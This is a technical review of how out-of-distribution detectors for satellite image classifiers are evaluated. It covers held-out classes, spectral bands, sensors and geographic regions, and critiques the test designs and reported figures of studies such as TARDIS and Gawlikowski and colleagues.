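Ekim and colleagues trained a network on nine of the ten EuroSAT classes, tested detection on the missing one, and repeated this for every class. Their detector, TARDIS (Test-time Addressing of Distribution Shifts at Scale), starts with a trained network, some known ID images and a collection of unlabelled images that may be ID or OOD. It works in four steps:

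1. Run all the images through the network and record the activations at one layer, keeping only the largest value in each channel.
2. Set aside 30% of the images for validation and group the rest into clusters with similar activations.
3. Label the unlabelled images in each cluster as ID if known ID images make up at least 10% of that cluster, and as OOD otherwise.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple classifier with a flat boundary, to predict these labels from the activations.

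The labels from step 3 are called surrogate labels because they stand in for the unknown true labels. Ekim and colleagues set the number of clusters to 0.3 times the number of images, so a cluster holds about three images on average. In any cluster of ten or fewer images, a single known ID image makes all the unlabelled ones count as ID.

For comparison, they trained an oracle, the same kind of classifier but with the true ID and OOD labels. The gap between the two shows how much guessing the labels lowers performance. The results below are averages over ten measurements, sorted by the AUROC of TARDIS.

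| Withheld class | Oracle AUROC | TARDIS AUROC | TARDIS FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-Lake | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Forest | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Industrial | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Pasture | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Annual Crop | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Permanent Crop | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Herbaceous Vegetation | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Residential | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| River | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
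| Highway | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The difference in AUROC between TARDIS and the oracle was statistically significant only for Pasture and River. But TARDIS scored lower on all nine classes where the two differ, so guessing the labels probably lowers AUROC slightly in general.

Ekim and colleagues call TARDIS post-hoc because it leaves the original network unchanged, but its logistic regression learns from unlabelled images, and in this experiment all of those came from the withheld class. The same class therefore supplied both the training and the test OOD data, so these scores do not measure how well a detector flags a class absent from its training data. The task resembles that of a user who has already collected many images from a new place and wants to know which to distrust. This is much easier than recognising the first image of an unknown class.

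It is also unclear which labels Ekim and colleagues treated as the truth when they scored TARDIS. The main text describes evaluation with surrogate labels, but they write in the supplement that they can check the results against known labels.

### What a low oracle score means

The oracle had the true labels and still reached an AUROC of only 0.63 for Highway, so wrong surrogate labels cannot explain that score. A low oracle score means that the chosen classifier could not separate the withheld class using the features it received. The information needed to separate it may still exist elsewhere in the network.

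Ekim and colleagues repeated the test with activations from ten of the network's 217 layers. Highway's FPR95 was 0.83 at the first convolutional layer, 0.08 at layer 139 and 0.24 at the last convolutional layer. For River, it was 0.47, 0.01 and 0.09 at the same layers. Early layers typically respond to simple colours and edges, which a highway shares with industrial and residential areas. At 10 metres per pixel, a road is also only a few pixels wide, and fields or houses fill much of the image.

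The oracle's results in the main comparison look like those from the first layer. Its FPR95 averages 0.28 over the ten classes. In the supplement, the average is 0.30 for the first layer and at most 0.17 for any other layer. This is hard to reconcile with Ekim and colleagues' statement that they selected the best layer for each experiment. Selecting layers that way would raise a different problem, because it requires labelled images from the test OOD set.

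Detection also depends on how the activations are condensed. Sea-Lake, the easiest class to detect, had an FPR95 of 0.00 when Ekim and colleagues kept the largest value in each channel. When they instead reduced the activations to ten numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method of compressing data, its FPR95 rose to 0.98, making the class almost undetectable.

The oracle is also not a strict upper limit. A support vector classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.943 across all the EuroSAT and disaster-image experiments, slightly above the 0.933 of logistic regression. Ekim and colleagues chose logistic regression because it was about 20 times faster.

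### What an average hides

TARDIS has a mean AUROC of 0.875 across the ten class experiments, but Ekim and colleagues report 0.95 for the same experiments when they compare it with five other detectors. The 0.95 is higher than the oracle's mean of 0.908, which they describe as an upper bound. The mean FPR95 also differs, at 0.34 in the class results and 0.16 in the comparison.

Different layers could explain the discrepancy. The text also mentions an AUROC of 0.97 for River, but the class results give 0.81 for TARDIS and 0.87 for the oracle. The other five detectors scored between 0.85 and 0.93, so TARDIS would rank first of six if 0.95 is right and fifth if 0.875 is right.

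The comparison gives a standard deviation of 0.02 across the ten experiments, but the standard deviation across classes is about 0.13. Highway accounts for much of that spread, and without it the mean would be 0.91. A reader who saw only "0.95 ± 0.02" would wrongly expect every class, including Highway, to be easy to detect.

Even a correct mean can hide a change that matters. If a new detector raised the AUROC for Highway from 0.56 to 0.74 and lowered it by 0.02 for each of the other nine classes, the mean would stay at 0.875. The new detector would still be a better choice for detecting unfamiliar roads, though not for detecting lakes.

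A mean over a rotation also gives every class equal weight, but new kinds of land will not appear in equal proportions, and many will resemble none of the ten classes. If the ten were a random sample of possible unknown classes, the 95% confidence interval for the average AUROC would run from about 0.78 to 0.97. They are not, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### How many splits a comparison needs

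Open-set recognition is the task of classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones. Researchers have long tested it by splitting a dataset's classes at random into known and unknown, and five such splits are standard. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020), for example, uses five random splits with six known and four unknown classes for CIFAR-10 and two datasets of digits. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it uses 20 known and 180 unknown classes.

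Researchers in this field often describe a split by its openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × N_train / (N_target + N_test))

Here N_train is the number of known classes in training, N_target the number of known classes to recognise in the test, and N_test the total number of classes in the test. With six known and four unknown classes, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or 13.4%. Higher openness generally means a harder task, but *Class Anchor Clustering* notes that the visual similarity of known and unknown classes matters too. On EuroSAT, for example, every test in the rotation has an openness of 2.7%, but the AUROC of TARDIS ranges from 0.56 to 1.00.

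Adding more unknown classes to a test is no substitute for including different kinds. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reports that adding random unknown classes, first 1,000 and then 10,000, lowered performance by only about 0.6%. Choosing unknown classes for their similarity to the known ones had roughly ten times the effect.

Whether five splits are enough depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. On AID, DPN-RS has a mean AUROC of 0.948 over the five random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.018. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±0.023. Narrowing it to ±0.01 would take around 15 splits if the standard deviation stayed the same.

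Comparing two methods can take far fewer splits if both are tested on the same ones. DPN+ had a higher AUROC than DPN-RS on all five random AID splits when both were scored by maximum probability. The lead ranged from 0.002 to 0.011 and averaged 0.008, with a standard error (the typical error of an average) of 0.002. Hard splits lowered both methods' AUROC, so the effect of split difficulty on the lead largely cancelled out.

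If each method had used its own five splits, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.012, larger than the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would have taken about 50 splits per method. *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (2022) warns that splits can differ between published methods because researchers run their own random trials.

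Publishing the splits lets later researchers test their own methods on the same held-out classes. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (2021) argues that averages over five random splits can vary widely when the measure is F1, which combines the precision and recall of the final decisions. Its appendix lists the classes in each split and gives the results for all five.

In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), seven detectors had average AUROCs between 0.883 and 0.896 on OOD data from within EuroSAT, with standard deviations of 0.034 to 0.058. The energy score's average was 0.003 higher than that of maximum softmax probability. The averages alone don't show whether the energy score was slightly better on every split or much better on some and worse on others.

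## Holding out spectral bands and sensors

Gawlikowski and colleagues (2022) split images by band to imitate a change of sensor. They assigned each of the red, green and blue channels of the images in AID, UC Merced and So2Sat LCZ42 to one of the three roles. The network learned to classify all of a dataset's classes from the in-distribution channel alone.

A lake appears in all three channels, so a detector gains nothing by recognising lakes. It has to pick up differences between the channels, such as brightness, contrast or how water stands out from vegetation.

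### Detection scores for the six assignments

In 2021, Gawlikowski and colleagues tried only the assignment in the first row of the table below. The table gives the average AUROC of DPN-RS from 2022, computed from precision.

| ID channel | Training OOD channel | Test OOD channel | AID | UC Merced | So2Sat LCZ42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Blue | 0.676 | 0.775 | 0.955 |
| Red | Blue | Green | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.820 |
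| Green | Red | Blue | 0.706 | 0.567 | 0.356 |
| Green | Blue | Red | 0.683 | 0.548 | 0.267 |
| Blue | Red | Green | 0.772 | 0.806 | 0.866 |
| Blue | Green | Red | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.962 |

The choice of channel barely affected classification. Across the six assignments on So2Sat LCZ42, DPN-RS classified 76.7% to 78.5% of in-distribution images correctly, but its detection score ranged from far below chance to nearly perfect.

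The networks' ability to tell the channels apart came mostly from the training OOD set. The ENN, which trains without OOD examples, had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53 on the two aerial datasets with precision as the score. On So2Sat LCZ42, its AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.59. Training a network only to classify scenes in one channel apparently does little to make it respond differently to another.

Gawlikowski and colleagues found that separation was best with blue as the ID channel. This holds on average for each dataset, but on So2Sat LCZ42 blue leads red only slightly (0.914 against 0.888), and the second-best single result uses red as the ID channel.

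They also concluded that lower resolution makes a band shift easier to detect, the reverse of their finding for withheld classes. The best scores on each dataset fit this conclusion, at 0.962 on So2Sat LCZ42, 0.814 on UC Merced and 0.772 on AID. But the averages over all six assignments are almost identical, at 0.704, 0.697 and 0.705 respectively. So2Sat LCZ42 has more extreme scores, and the two assignments with green as the ID channel bring its average down to the level of the others. With maximum probability as the detection score, its average is modestly higher, at 0.744 against 0.699 and 0.705.

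Even that lead is hard to attribute to resolution, because the datasets also differ in sensor, classes and number of images. For the aerial datasets, Gawlikowski and colleagues used a ResNet50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet's colour photographs, but for So2Sat LCZ42 they used a network designed for local climate zones. Shrinking the aerial images and repeating the test with the same network would isolate the effect of resolution.

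### Why green fails as the ID channel

On So2Sat LCZ42, Gawlikowski and colleagues found better separation when the training OOD channel was more similar to the ID channel. With red as ID data, training on green and testing on blue gave 0.955, while swapping the two gave 0.820. But the first result may be higher because blue is easier to tell from red than green is. Testing both networks on the same one of the dataset's other bands would show whether the training channel made the difference.

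The low scores for green suggest a more specific explanation: the network may arrange images along a line from red through green to blue, and learn from the training OOD set which direction counts as unfamiliar. If so, with red as the ID channel and green as the training OOD channel, blue would lie farther out in the same direction and be easy to flag. With blue as the training OOD channel instead, green would lie between red and blue and be harder to flag. With green as the ID channel and red as the training OOD channel, blue would lie on the far side of green, so the network would rate it as even more familiar than green.

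This arrangement predicts the pattern in all six So2Sat LCZ42 results, including the two below chance. It fits UC Merced less well and fails on AID, where green was a better ID channel than red. Gawlikowski and colleagues did not test it, but they could by training on OOD channels from both sides of green, for example red and blue together, and testing on a fourth band.

Detection performance also depends on which score is computed from the network's output. With green as the ID channel and red as the training OOD channel, DPN-RS had an AUROC of 0.564 using maximum probability but 0.356 using precision. The difference was larger for the older DPN based on the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence. With blue as the ID channel, green as the training OOD channel and red as the test OOD channel, its AUROC was 0.903 using maximum probability and 0.080 using precision. An AUROC so far below 0.5 means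 that precision separated the two channels well but ranked them in the wrong order.

### Wavelength, haze and correlation

Gawlikowski and colleagues attribute the differences between assignments to how similar the channels are. Similarity can be measured in several ways, and which channel is least like the others depends on the measure. The table below combines the band centres listed in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) with statistics for So2Sat LCZ42 from TorchGeo, a software library for satellite data. The scattering column follows from the rule that air molecules scatter light in proportion to 1/wavelength⁴.

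| Sentinel-2 band | Centre | Scattering relative to red | Mean value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 490 nm | 3.4 | 0.124 | 0.040 |
| Green | 560 nm | 2.0 | 0.109 | 0.048 |
| Red | 665 nm | 1.0 | 0.101 | 0.066 |

Sentinel-2's blue band is centred 70 nanometres from its green band, and its red band is centred 105 nanometres from green. If distance in wavelength decided the result, red would stand out most and so make the best ID channel. Green's position in the middle can explain why it did badly on two datasets, but wavelength doesn't explain why blue did best on all three. These distances don't apply to the aerial images, because the cameras that took them have their own colour filters.

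Scattering is a better candidate, because it affects blue light more than green or red. Haze adds light to the whole image, which raises brightness and reduces contrast. In So2Sat LCZ42, blue has the highest mean and the smallest spread, although plants and soil usually reflect less blue light than green. This suggests that the atmosphere contributes strongly to the blue band.

Sentinel-2 images come in two versions, one with reflectance measured at the top of the atmosphere and one corrected to estimate reflectance at the ground. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) uses both versions for 65 dates. Comparing them would directly test whether haze makes blue easy to separate. If it does, blue's advantage should shrink in the corrected images. Haze is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since blue also did best on UC Merced, whose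 images were taken from aircraft, through less air.

Correlations between the bands are of little help. *Channel-Based Attention for LCC Using Sentinel-2 Time Series* (2021) reports correlations above 0.92 among blue, green and red in images of Réunion. *Sequential Feature Selection for Efficient Landslide Segmentation from Multi-Spectral Data* (2026) correlated each band of landslide images with a greyscale version of the image and got 0.987 for red, 0.979 for green and 0.951 for blue. Blue is again the least typical, but common greyscale formulas give blue the smallest weight, which alone could lower its correlation.

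Correlation between bands is also the wrong measure of how hard a held-out band is to detect. If one band were always twice as bright as another, their correlation would be 1, but a detector could often tell them apart by brightness alone.

### Brightness and normalisation

A detector might therefore be relying on brightness alone, which is much simpler than recognising a sensor. If pixel values followed normal distributions with the means in the table, a random blue pixel would be brighter than a random red one about 62% of the time, so brightness would give an AUROC of roughly 0.62. Averaging over a whole patch could raise the AUROC because it removes some of the variation between pixels.

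Contrast may be more useful than brightness, because the standard deviation of red is about 1.7 times that of blue. Green falls between red and blue in mean, spread and scattering, so any of the three could produce the line described above. A fair test would score every image by its mean or standard deviation, use the training OOD channel to choose whether high or low scores count as OOD, and compare the six AUROCs with those of DPN-RS. If they were similar, the experiment would provide little evidence about more complex detectors.

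How much of this information reaches the network depends on normalisation, the rescaling of pixel values before training. TorchGeo stores a separate mean and standard deviation for each band. Applying them gives every band a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes the overall differences in brightness and spread between bands. The network would then have to use finer differences, such as the brightness of forests relative to roads.

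Normalising all three channels with the ID channel's mean and standard deviation has the opposite effect. With blue as the ID channel, red images would have a mean of −0.57 and a standard deviation of 1.68, so they would look darker and have much higher contrast than the training images. This is closer to what happens in use, because a system that has not detected a change of sensor keeps applying its old values. Gawlikowski and colleagues do not say which normalisation they used, and the choice could change the scores considerably.

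### What changes with a real sensor

The three channels come from the same sensor at practically the same moment, and their pixels line up. A new satellite may differ in resolution, noise, viewing angle and time of day as well as in its bands, but its red band will probably be much closer to the old red band than the old blue band is. A band split therefore leaves out most of what changes with a sensor and exaggerates the difference in bands. It most closely resembles the error of storing a file's bands in the wrong order.

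Another test by Gawlikowski and colleagues suggests how much resolution matters. They trained DPN-RS with UC Merced as ID data and used AID and So2Sat LCZ42 as OOD data. With AID for training and So2Sat LCZ42 for testing, the AUROC was 1.00. With the roles swapped, it was 0.897 by maximum probability and 0.872 by precision. Gawlikowski and colleagues point to the similar resolution of AID and UC Merced. Training a network to reject images with 10-metre pixels does little to prepare it to reject aerial images that resemble its ID data. The classes also differ between these datasets, so the test does not measure sensor change alone.

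Some changes of band or sensor can be identified without a learned detector. An ordinary image network has a fixed number of input channels, so it cannot process a file with extra bands. The file's metadata usually record which satellite took the image. A learned detector is more useful for problems not recorded in the metadata, such as a degraded sensor or a calibration error.

Recent work on unseen bands has concentrated on classifying images from them accurately, whereas a band split tests whether a detector rejects those images. In *GeoCrossBench*, Tamazyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2025) point out that most labelled images come from older satellites, while new satellites keep adding different kinds of data. Their benchmark tests models on the bands used in training, on bands with no overlap with the training bands, and on images that contain the training bands plus others. They also developed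 a baseline, χViT, from a network that can accept different sets of bands.

### The same shift under the opposite rule

*OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) requires OOD detectors to tolerate changes in image source. The benchmark has 157,674 images in 189 classes from five sources: two sets of satellite colour images, one of aerial colour images, one of colour images from multispectral sensors, and one of infrared images. The main experiment uses 94 classes from one satellite source for training. Test images of those classes count as ID even if they come from another source, and only images of other classes count as OOD.

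Under Xiang and colleagues' rule, a detector should accept an infrared image of a known class, while the rule that Gawlikowski and colleagues use for bands treats the same image as OOD. If a detector flags 80 of 100 such images, it has caught 80% of the OOD data under the second rule but raised 80 false alarms under the first.

Xiang and colleagues distinguish two types of sensor change. Resampling bias, where the imagery is of the same kind but differs in angle, height, resolution or date, lowered average performance by about 20–30%. A change of modality, such as from satellite colour images to infrared, lowered it by about 30–40%. They do not specify whether these are relative drops or percentage points, but either would be severe. For example, an AUROC of 0.90 would fall to 0.59 if the drop were 35% in relative terms, and to 0.55 if it were 35 percentage points.

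They take the drops as a sign that detectors are highly sensitive to covariate shift and often mistake ID data for OOD data. The test design supports this better for resampling bias than for a change of modality. In the resampling test, the OOD data include unknown classes from the original source, so a detector that reacts to the new source rates shifted ID images as more likely to be OOD than unshifted OOD images, which lowers its AUROC.

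In the modality test, both the ID images and the near-OOD images come from the new source. If the new source raised all their OOD scores by the same amount, it would cause many false alarms at the old threshold but leave the AUROC unchanged. A lower near-OOD AUROC therefore means the detector has become worse at telling known classes from unknown ones, probably because the network no longer recognises the known classes well. Reporting false alarms at a threshold set on the original source would show how much the score shift and the poorer separation each contribute.

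More elaborate methods did not solve either problem. In every source, maximum softmax probability beat most of the methods that require special training. Varying the training images helped in some cases, for example when blending pairs of images reduced the effect of resampling bias, but no technique did well in all cases.

### When to flag a changed sensor

Neither rule is right for every use. If the classifier still works on the new sensor, flagging its images wastes good predictions, and if it doesn't, accepting them produces wrong maps. The decision depends on the classifier's accuracy a on the shifted images and on the cost of mistakes. Suppose that checking a flagged image by hand costs 1 unit and accepting a wrong label costs c. Flagging is then cheaper when

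(1 − a) × c > 1

Almansour and Tonguz's smallest network classifies shifted images with 84.4% accuracy. If a wrong label carries a penalty of 10 units, accepting an image carries an average penalty of 1.56, so flagging every image gives a lower total. If the penalty is 5 units, the average falls to 0.78 and accepting every image is better. A detector that flagged only the misclassified images would do better than either policy.

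Gawlikowski and colleagues report classification accuracy only for the ID channel, so their band experiments don't show whether the network would have misclassified the images it flags as OOD. If a network trained on blue still classified most red images correctly, its AUROC of 0.962 would partly measure how well it rejects usable images. Reporting accuracy on the test channel alongside the detection score would let readers interpret the result whether they count every image from a new band as OOD or only those the network misclassifies.

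### Radar and optical images together

A system with two sensors can also ignore one that seems unreliable and continue with the other. Radar emits microwaves that pass through clouds, whereas clouds block the reflected sunlight that optical sensors record. *Impact assessment of missing data in model predictions for Earth observation applications* (2024) treats a missing source at test time as a special case of domain shift. A corrupted or clouded source is harder to notice than a missing one because it may look like valid input.

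One solution gives each source its own detector, which estimates the probability that the source is in-distribution. With p_r for radar and p_o for optical data, the predicted probability that a class is present is

ŷ = p_r p_o ŷ_both + p_r (1 − p_o) ŷ_radar + (1 − p_r) p_o ŷ_optical + (1 − p_r)(1 − p_o) × 0.5

where ŷ_both, ŷ_radar and ŷ_optical are the network's predictions from both sources or from one alone. If neither source is reliable, the result moves towards 0.5, which expresses ignorance. Training includes passes with one source masked out, so that the network learns to work with the other.

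For example, clouds might cover a forest, giving p_o = 0.2 and p_r = 0.9. If the network's probability of forest is 0.2 from both sources together, 0.7 from radar alone and 0.1 from the optical image alone, the weighted result is 0.58. The system would report forest, which the ordinary combined prediction would have missed.

One test applied this method to BigEarthNet-MM, a collection of paired Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images from ten European countries. The detectors trained on vegetation as in-distribution data and on urban and industrial classes as out-of-distribution data, while sand and water classes were held back for testing. Other test sets contained clouds, snow or artificial noise. On 197 fully cloud-covered images, classification suffered less with this method than in the other networks that used optical data. On clear images, the method classified slightly less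 well than ordinary fusion.

The optical detector separated heavy cloud and corrupted optical images well. The radar detector had some success, but only with unknown classes and corrupted radar images. It correctly did not separate cloudy scenes, since clouds leave the radar image almost unchanged. A single OOD label for each optical and radar pair would have hidden that difference, and the usable radar image would have been discarded along with the clouded optical one.

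## Holding out geographic regions

Holding out a region changes where the images come from but keeps the classes and the sensor the same. This split is closer to everyday use than holding out a band, because people often train a network on regions that have labels and apply it to regions that don't. Its results are easy to misread, since two regions differ in many ways besides their landscapes.

### Ways to draw the boundary

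Evaluators can group images by named region, by coordinates or by event. Splitting by named region tests a situation that users recognise, such as using a model trained on European images in Asia, but evaluators have to decide which places belong together. Gawlikowski and colleagues put Melbourne in their group for Europe and North America, and Dhaka and Islamabad in their group for South America, Africa and the Middle East.

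Splitting by coordinates avoids that judgement. To test western against eastern Europe, Ekim and colleagues divided EuroSAT at the midpoint of its longitude range. The drawback is that a pasture just west of the line counts as ID, while a similar one a few kilometres east counts as OOD.

Ekim and colleagues made splits by event from xBD, a collection of detailed satellite images taken before and after floods, storms, fires and earthquakes. They trained on images of one disaster and tested on another. Two disasters can differ in place, date and type of damage at once, so the score cannot show which difference the detector responded to.

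Evaluators also choose how far apart the training and test data should be geographically. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (2022) describes three of the several ready-made splits that come with *So2Sat LCZ42*. One assigns patches to training and testing at random, one divides each city into separate training and testing areas, and one reserves ten cities from different cultural zones for testing. Zhu and colleagues also offer a version that divides each reserved city in half, with the western half for validation and the eastern half for testing. Anyone who tunes a detector on the western halves has therefore used images of the test cities.

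### City groups in So2Sat LCZ42

Gawlikowski and colleagues (2022) ran their region experiments only on So2Sat LCZ42, because AID and UC Merced have no location information. They formed three groups from 35 of its cities:

| Group | Cities | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly Europe and North America | 12, including London, Rome and New York | Fewer high-rise buildings |
| China and Japan | 11, including Beijing, Shanghai and Tokyo | Many high-rise buildings |
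| South America, Africa and the Middle East | 12, including Lima, Cairo and Istanbul | Many crowded, disorganised settlements |

Gawlikowski and colleagues assigned the groups to the three roles and repeated the experiment with all classes, with urban zones alone and with vegetation zones alone. DPN-RS and DPN+ gave the best detection and classification results in almost all cases, while the two older DPNs did poorly under some assignments. The best detection score was higher for urban zones alone than for all classes, and lower for vegetation zones alone. This is plausible because building styles probably vary more between these regions than tree cover does. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the regional shift is almost as strong in vegetation zones as in urban zones.

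Detection was poor when the ID data came from China and Japan, the training OOD data from South America, Africa and the Middle East, and the test OOD data from Europe and North America. Gawlikowski and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of the training OOD cities, which they think made the learned boundary less effective at detecting European and North American cities.

This explanation is surprising because variety in the training OOD data helped in the outlier exposure experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues. Another possibility is that European and American cities look more like Chinese and Japanese ones than the training OOD cities do. The network could then learn to reject crowded, disorganised settlements and accept everything else.

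Two comparisons would help decide between these explanations. The first would keep the ID data and the test OOD set fixed but reduce the 12 training OOD cities to the six South American ones, using the same number of images. If diversity is the problem, the narrower set should give a higher AUROC. The second would use the ENN, which needs no training OOD set, to separate China and Japan from each of the other two groups. A lower AUROC for Europe and North America would suggest that those cities are more similar to the ID data.

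### Western and eastern Europe, floods and fires

The table shows Ekim and colleagues' results for splits by longitude, event and date. The oracle is the version of their detector trained on true labels.

| ID data | OOD data | Oracle AUROC | TARDIS AUROC | TARDIS FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Nepal flooding | US Midwest flooding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
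| Santa Rosa wildfire | Woolsey wildfire | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Woolsey wildfire | Santa Rosa wildfire | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Hurricane Matthew | Nepal flooding | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Hurricane Matthew | Mexico earthquake | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Portugal wildfire, one date | Portugal wildfire, other date | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

As in the class experiments, TARDIS had already learned from images in the OOD data, so these scores do not show how it would respond to the first images from a new region.

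Ekim and colleagues chose the disaster pairs to vary both the type of disaster and the distance between the places. AUROC was 1.00 and 0.98 for the two distant pairs, and 0.93 and 0.94 for the two nearby pairs. At either distance, having the same type of disaster made little difference. This suggests that location matters more than damage, but there is only one pair for each combination of distance and type, so other differences between the images could produce the same pattern.

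The two Californian wildfires give identical results, including the standard deviations, whichever one is held out. Swapping them means training a different network, so exact agreement is unlikely, and the table may count one experiment twice. As in the class experiments, the reported average doesn't match the individual results. TARDIS's seven AUROCs have a mean of 0.95, but Ekim and colleagues report 0.98, which is higher than the oracle's mean of 0.96.

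Detection depends heavily on which layer supplies the activations. For the split of Europe, Ekim and colleagues found an FPR95 of 0.09 at one of the earlier layers and 0.77 at the last convolutional layer, the worst of the ten they tried. For withheld highways, however, detection was much better at the last layer than at the first. This is probably because the later layers keep what distinguishes the classes and discard much of what distinguishes one part of Europe from another. Detectors that use only the end of the network may therefore miss a regional shift, but a shift that has disappeared by the last layer may also have little effect on the classification.

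### Field boundaries around the world

Ekim and colleagues also applied TARDIS to a network that outlines farm fields. The network takes two Sentinel-2 images of the same place, one from the planting season and one from the harvest, and labels each pixel as field, field boundary or background. Its training data, *Fields of The World* (2024), contain about 70,000 samples from 24 countries and regions on four continents.

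The in-distribution set had 500 training patches, and the unlabelled set had 1,200 patches from random places on land. TARDIS flagged patches as out-of-distribution most often in deserts, such as the Sahara, inner Australia and Patagonia, and in polar areas, including Icelandic glaciers and the South Pole. Ekim and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which mostly show moderately moist farmland.

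The map is plausible, but nobody had true labels to check it against. The flags in the most extreme places may also be of little use. A glacier has no fields, so a network that labels every pixel there as background is correct, however unfamiliar the image is. Flags in farming areas without training data would be more useful, because people need field maps there and the network could easily get them wrong.

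Ekim and colleagues estimate that TARDIS could screen mainland Africa on a single GPU in under four hours, at 0.003 seconds per patch of 6.55 square kilometres. They timed only the classification of activations that the network had already computed, so a complete run would take longer.

### Neighbouring patches

Nearby places tend to look alike, which is called spatial autocorrelation. If an evaluator splits the ID region at random, many test patches lie next to training patches or overlap them. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Limited Data Hyperspectral Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2022) measured this overlap for patches of 9 by 9 pixels. In images of Botswana, choosing training pixels at random exposed the network to parts of at least 95% of the validation and test patches. Choosing one connected training area instead reduced the share to 29%.

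Such a split overstates classification accuracy on ID images, and it can inflate a detector's AUROC too. Suppose a detector gives these OOD scores:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID region, next to training patches | 0.1, 0.2 |
| ID region, in towns without training patches | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Withheld region | 0.5, 0.7 |

When the ID test images neighbour training patches, AUROC is 1. When they come from the other towns, the withheld region scores higher in only three of the four pairs, so AUROC falls to 0.75. In the first case, the detector may only be recognising places it has already seen. The lower scores on unseen regions in the 2021 study by Gawlikowski and colleagues are consistent with this effect.

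Dataset builders now try to separate training, validation and test sets geographically. *reBEN* (2024), a revision of the BigEarthNet collection, replaced a grid-based split that had produced highly correlated sets. The new split takes training patches from the outer frame of each area, validation patches from an inner frame and test patches from the middle. It also keeps overlapping patches from the same season in the same set. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models Against a Supervised Baseline* (2025), which maps Alpine habitats, assigns blocks about 1.5 kilometres wide to the three sets. For its test of change over time, it also removes training and validation patches within 128 metres of the test area, which reduces the labelled training and validation area by about 9%.

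*Fields of The World* gives some evidence that having training patches next to test patches does not always affect results. It assigns patches to the sets in three-by-three blocks, so a patch at the edge of a test block can touch a training patch, but the middle one cannot. The network did not perform significantly differently on the two kinds of patch in any country, and *Fields of The World* concludes that spatial autocorrelation does not influence its test results. That conclusion is too strong, because a patch is only about 2.6 kilometres wide at 10 metres per pixel, and even the middle patch may be close to training data. Farms within a few kilometres often share soils, crops and field shapes, in which case the nearby training data would improve results on both kinds of test patch.

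Neighbouring patches can also lower a detector's score. In the split of Europe by longitude, some OOD patches lie just across the line from ID patches. It is reasonable for a detector to treat these patches alike, but doing so lowers its AUROC. Excluding a wide strip along the line would show how much this affects the result.

### The mix of classes

Regions also differ in how common each class is. Suppose a detector gives every forest image a score of 0.2 and every pasture image a score of 0.8 in either region. The ID region is 80% forest and 20% pasture, and the withheld region has the opposite mix. In 64% of random pairs, the withheld image is pasture and the ID image is forest, so the withheld image scores higher. In another 32%, both images show the same class, so their scores tie, and each tie counts as half a win. The AUROC is therefore 0.80, even though the detector gives the same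 score to images of the same class from both regions.

Ekim and colleagues call such changes in proportions "subpopulation shift", a special case of covariate shift. This shift can matter for a map as a whole, but it is no reason to distrust the label of an individual forest image.

Gawlikowski and colleagues ran separate experiments on urban and vegetation zones, which removes part of this confound because a region no longer stands out for having more parks. But the mix of urban zones still varies by region, so a detector could separate Chinese and Japanese cities from European ones partly by how often "compact high-rise" appears.

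A simple correction is to calculate AUROC separately for each class and average the results. In the forest and pasture example, this would give 0.5, the correct score for a detector that ignores region. The correction works only for classes that occur on both sides of the split. *Habitat classification from satellite observations with sparse annotations* (2022) avoided a regional split because some of its habitats are so local that they would be missing from some regions. Withholding a region that has a habitat found nowhere else would also withhold a class, so the test would mix semantic and covariate shift.

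### Season and acquisition date

If all ID images show fields in June and all images from the withheld region show fields in October, a detector that measures only how green the fields are could separate the regions perfectly, even if the two regions look identical in any given month.

The Portuguese wildfire images show how much a change of date can contribute to detection scores. TARDIS separated images of the same area taken before and after the fire with an AUROC of 0.95, slightly higher than for the two fires in California. Fire damage probably explains part of this, but the images may also differ in vegetation, light and haze. These can also differ between two disaster areas.

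In the worldwide run, Ekim and colleagues used fixed dates for each hemisphere. In the north, the planting image came from April to June and the harvest image from September to November. Where farmers sow in autumn and harvest in spring, these dates don't match the seasons the network was trained on. TARDIS might flag such a place because of the image dates, even though images from the right months would resemble the training data.

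To separate the effect of region from that of season, an evaluator could use images of both regions in both seasons, which Sentinel-2's frequent coverage makes feasible in many places. If the ID data were June images of one region, there would be three OOD test sets: the same region in October, the other region in June and the other region in October. If the two October sets had similar AUROCs and the June set had an AUROC close to 0.5, the detector would be responding to the season.

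### The debate over spatial cross-validation

Environmental scientists have argued for years about how far test data should be from training data. They often evaluate maps by cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests on each part after training on the others. Random cross-validation assigns data to the parts at random, while spatial cross-validation withholds whole areas.

Random and spatial cross-validation can give very different results. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of soil worms for which R², the share of variation the model explains, was 0.46 with random cross-validation and 0.19 with spatial cross-validation. For a map of a leaf property, the figures were 0.62 and 0.30.
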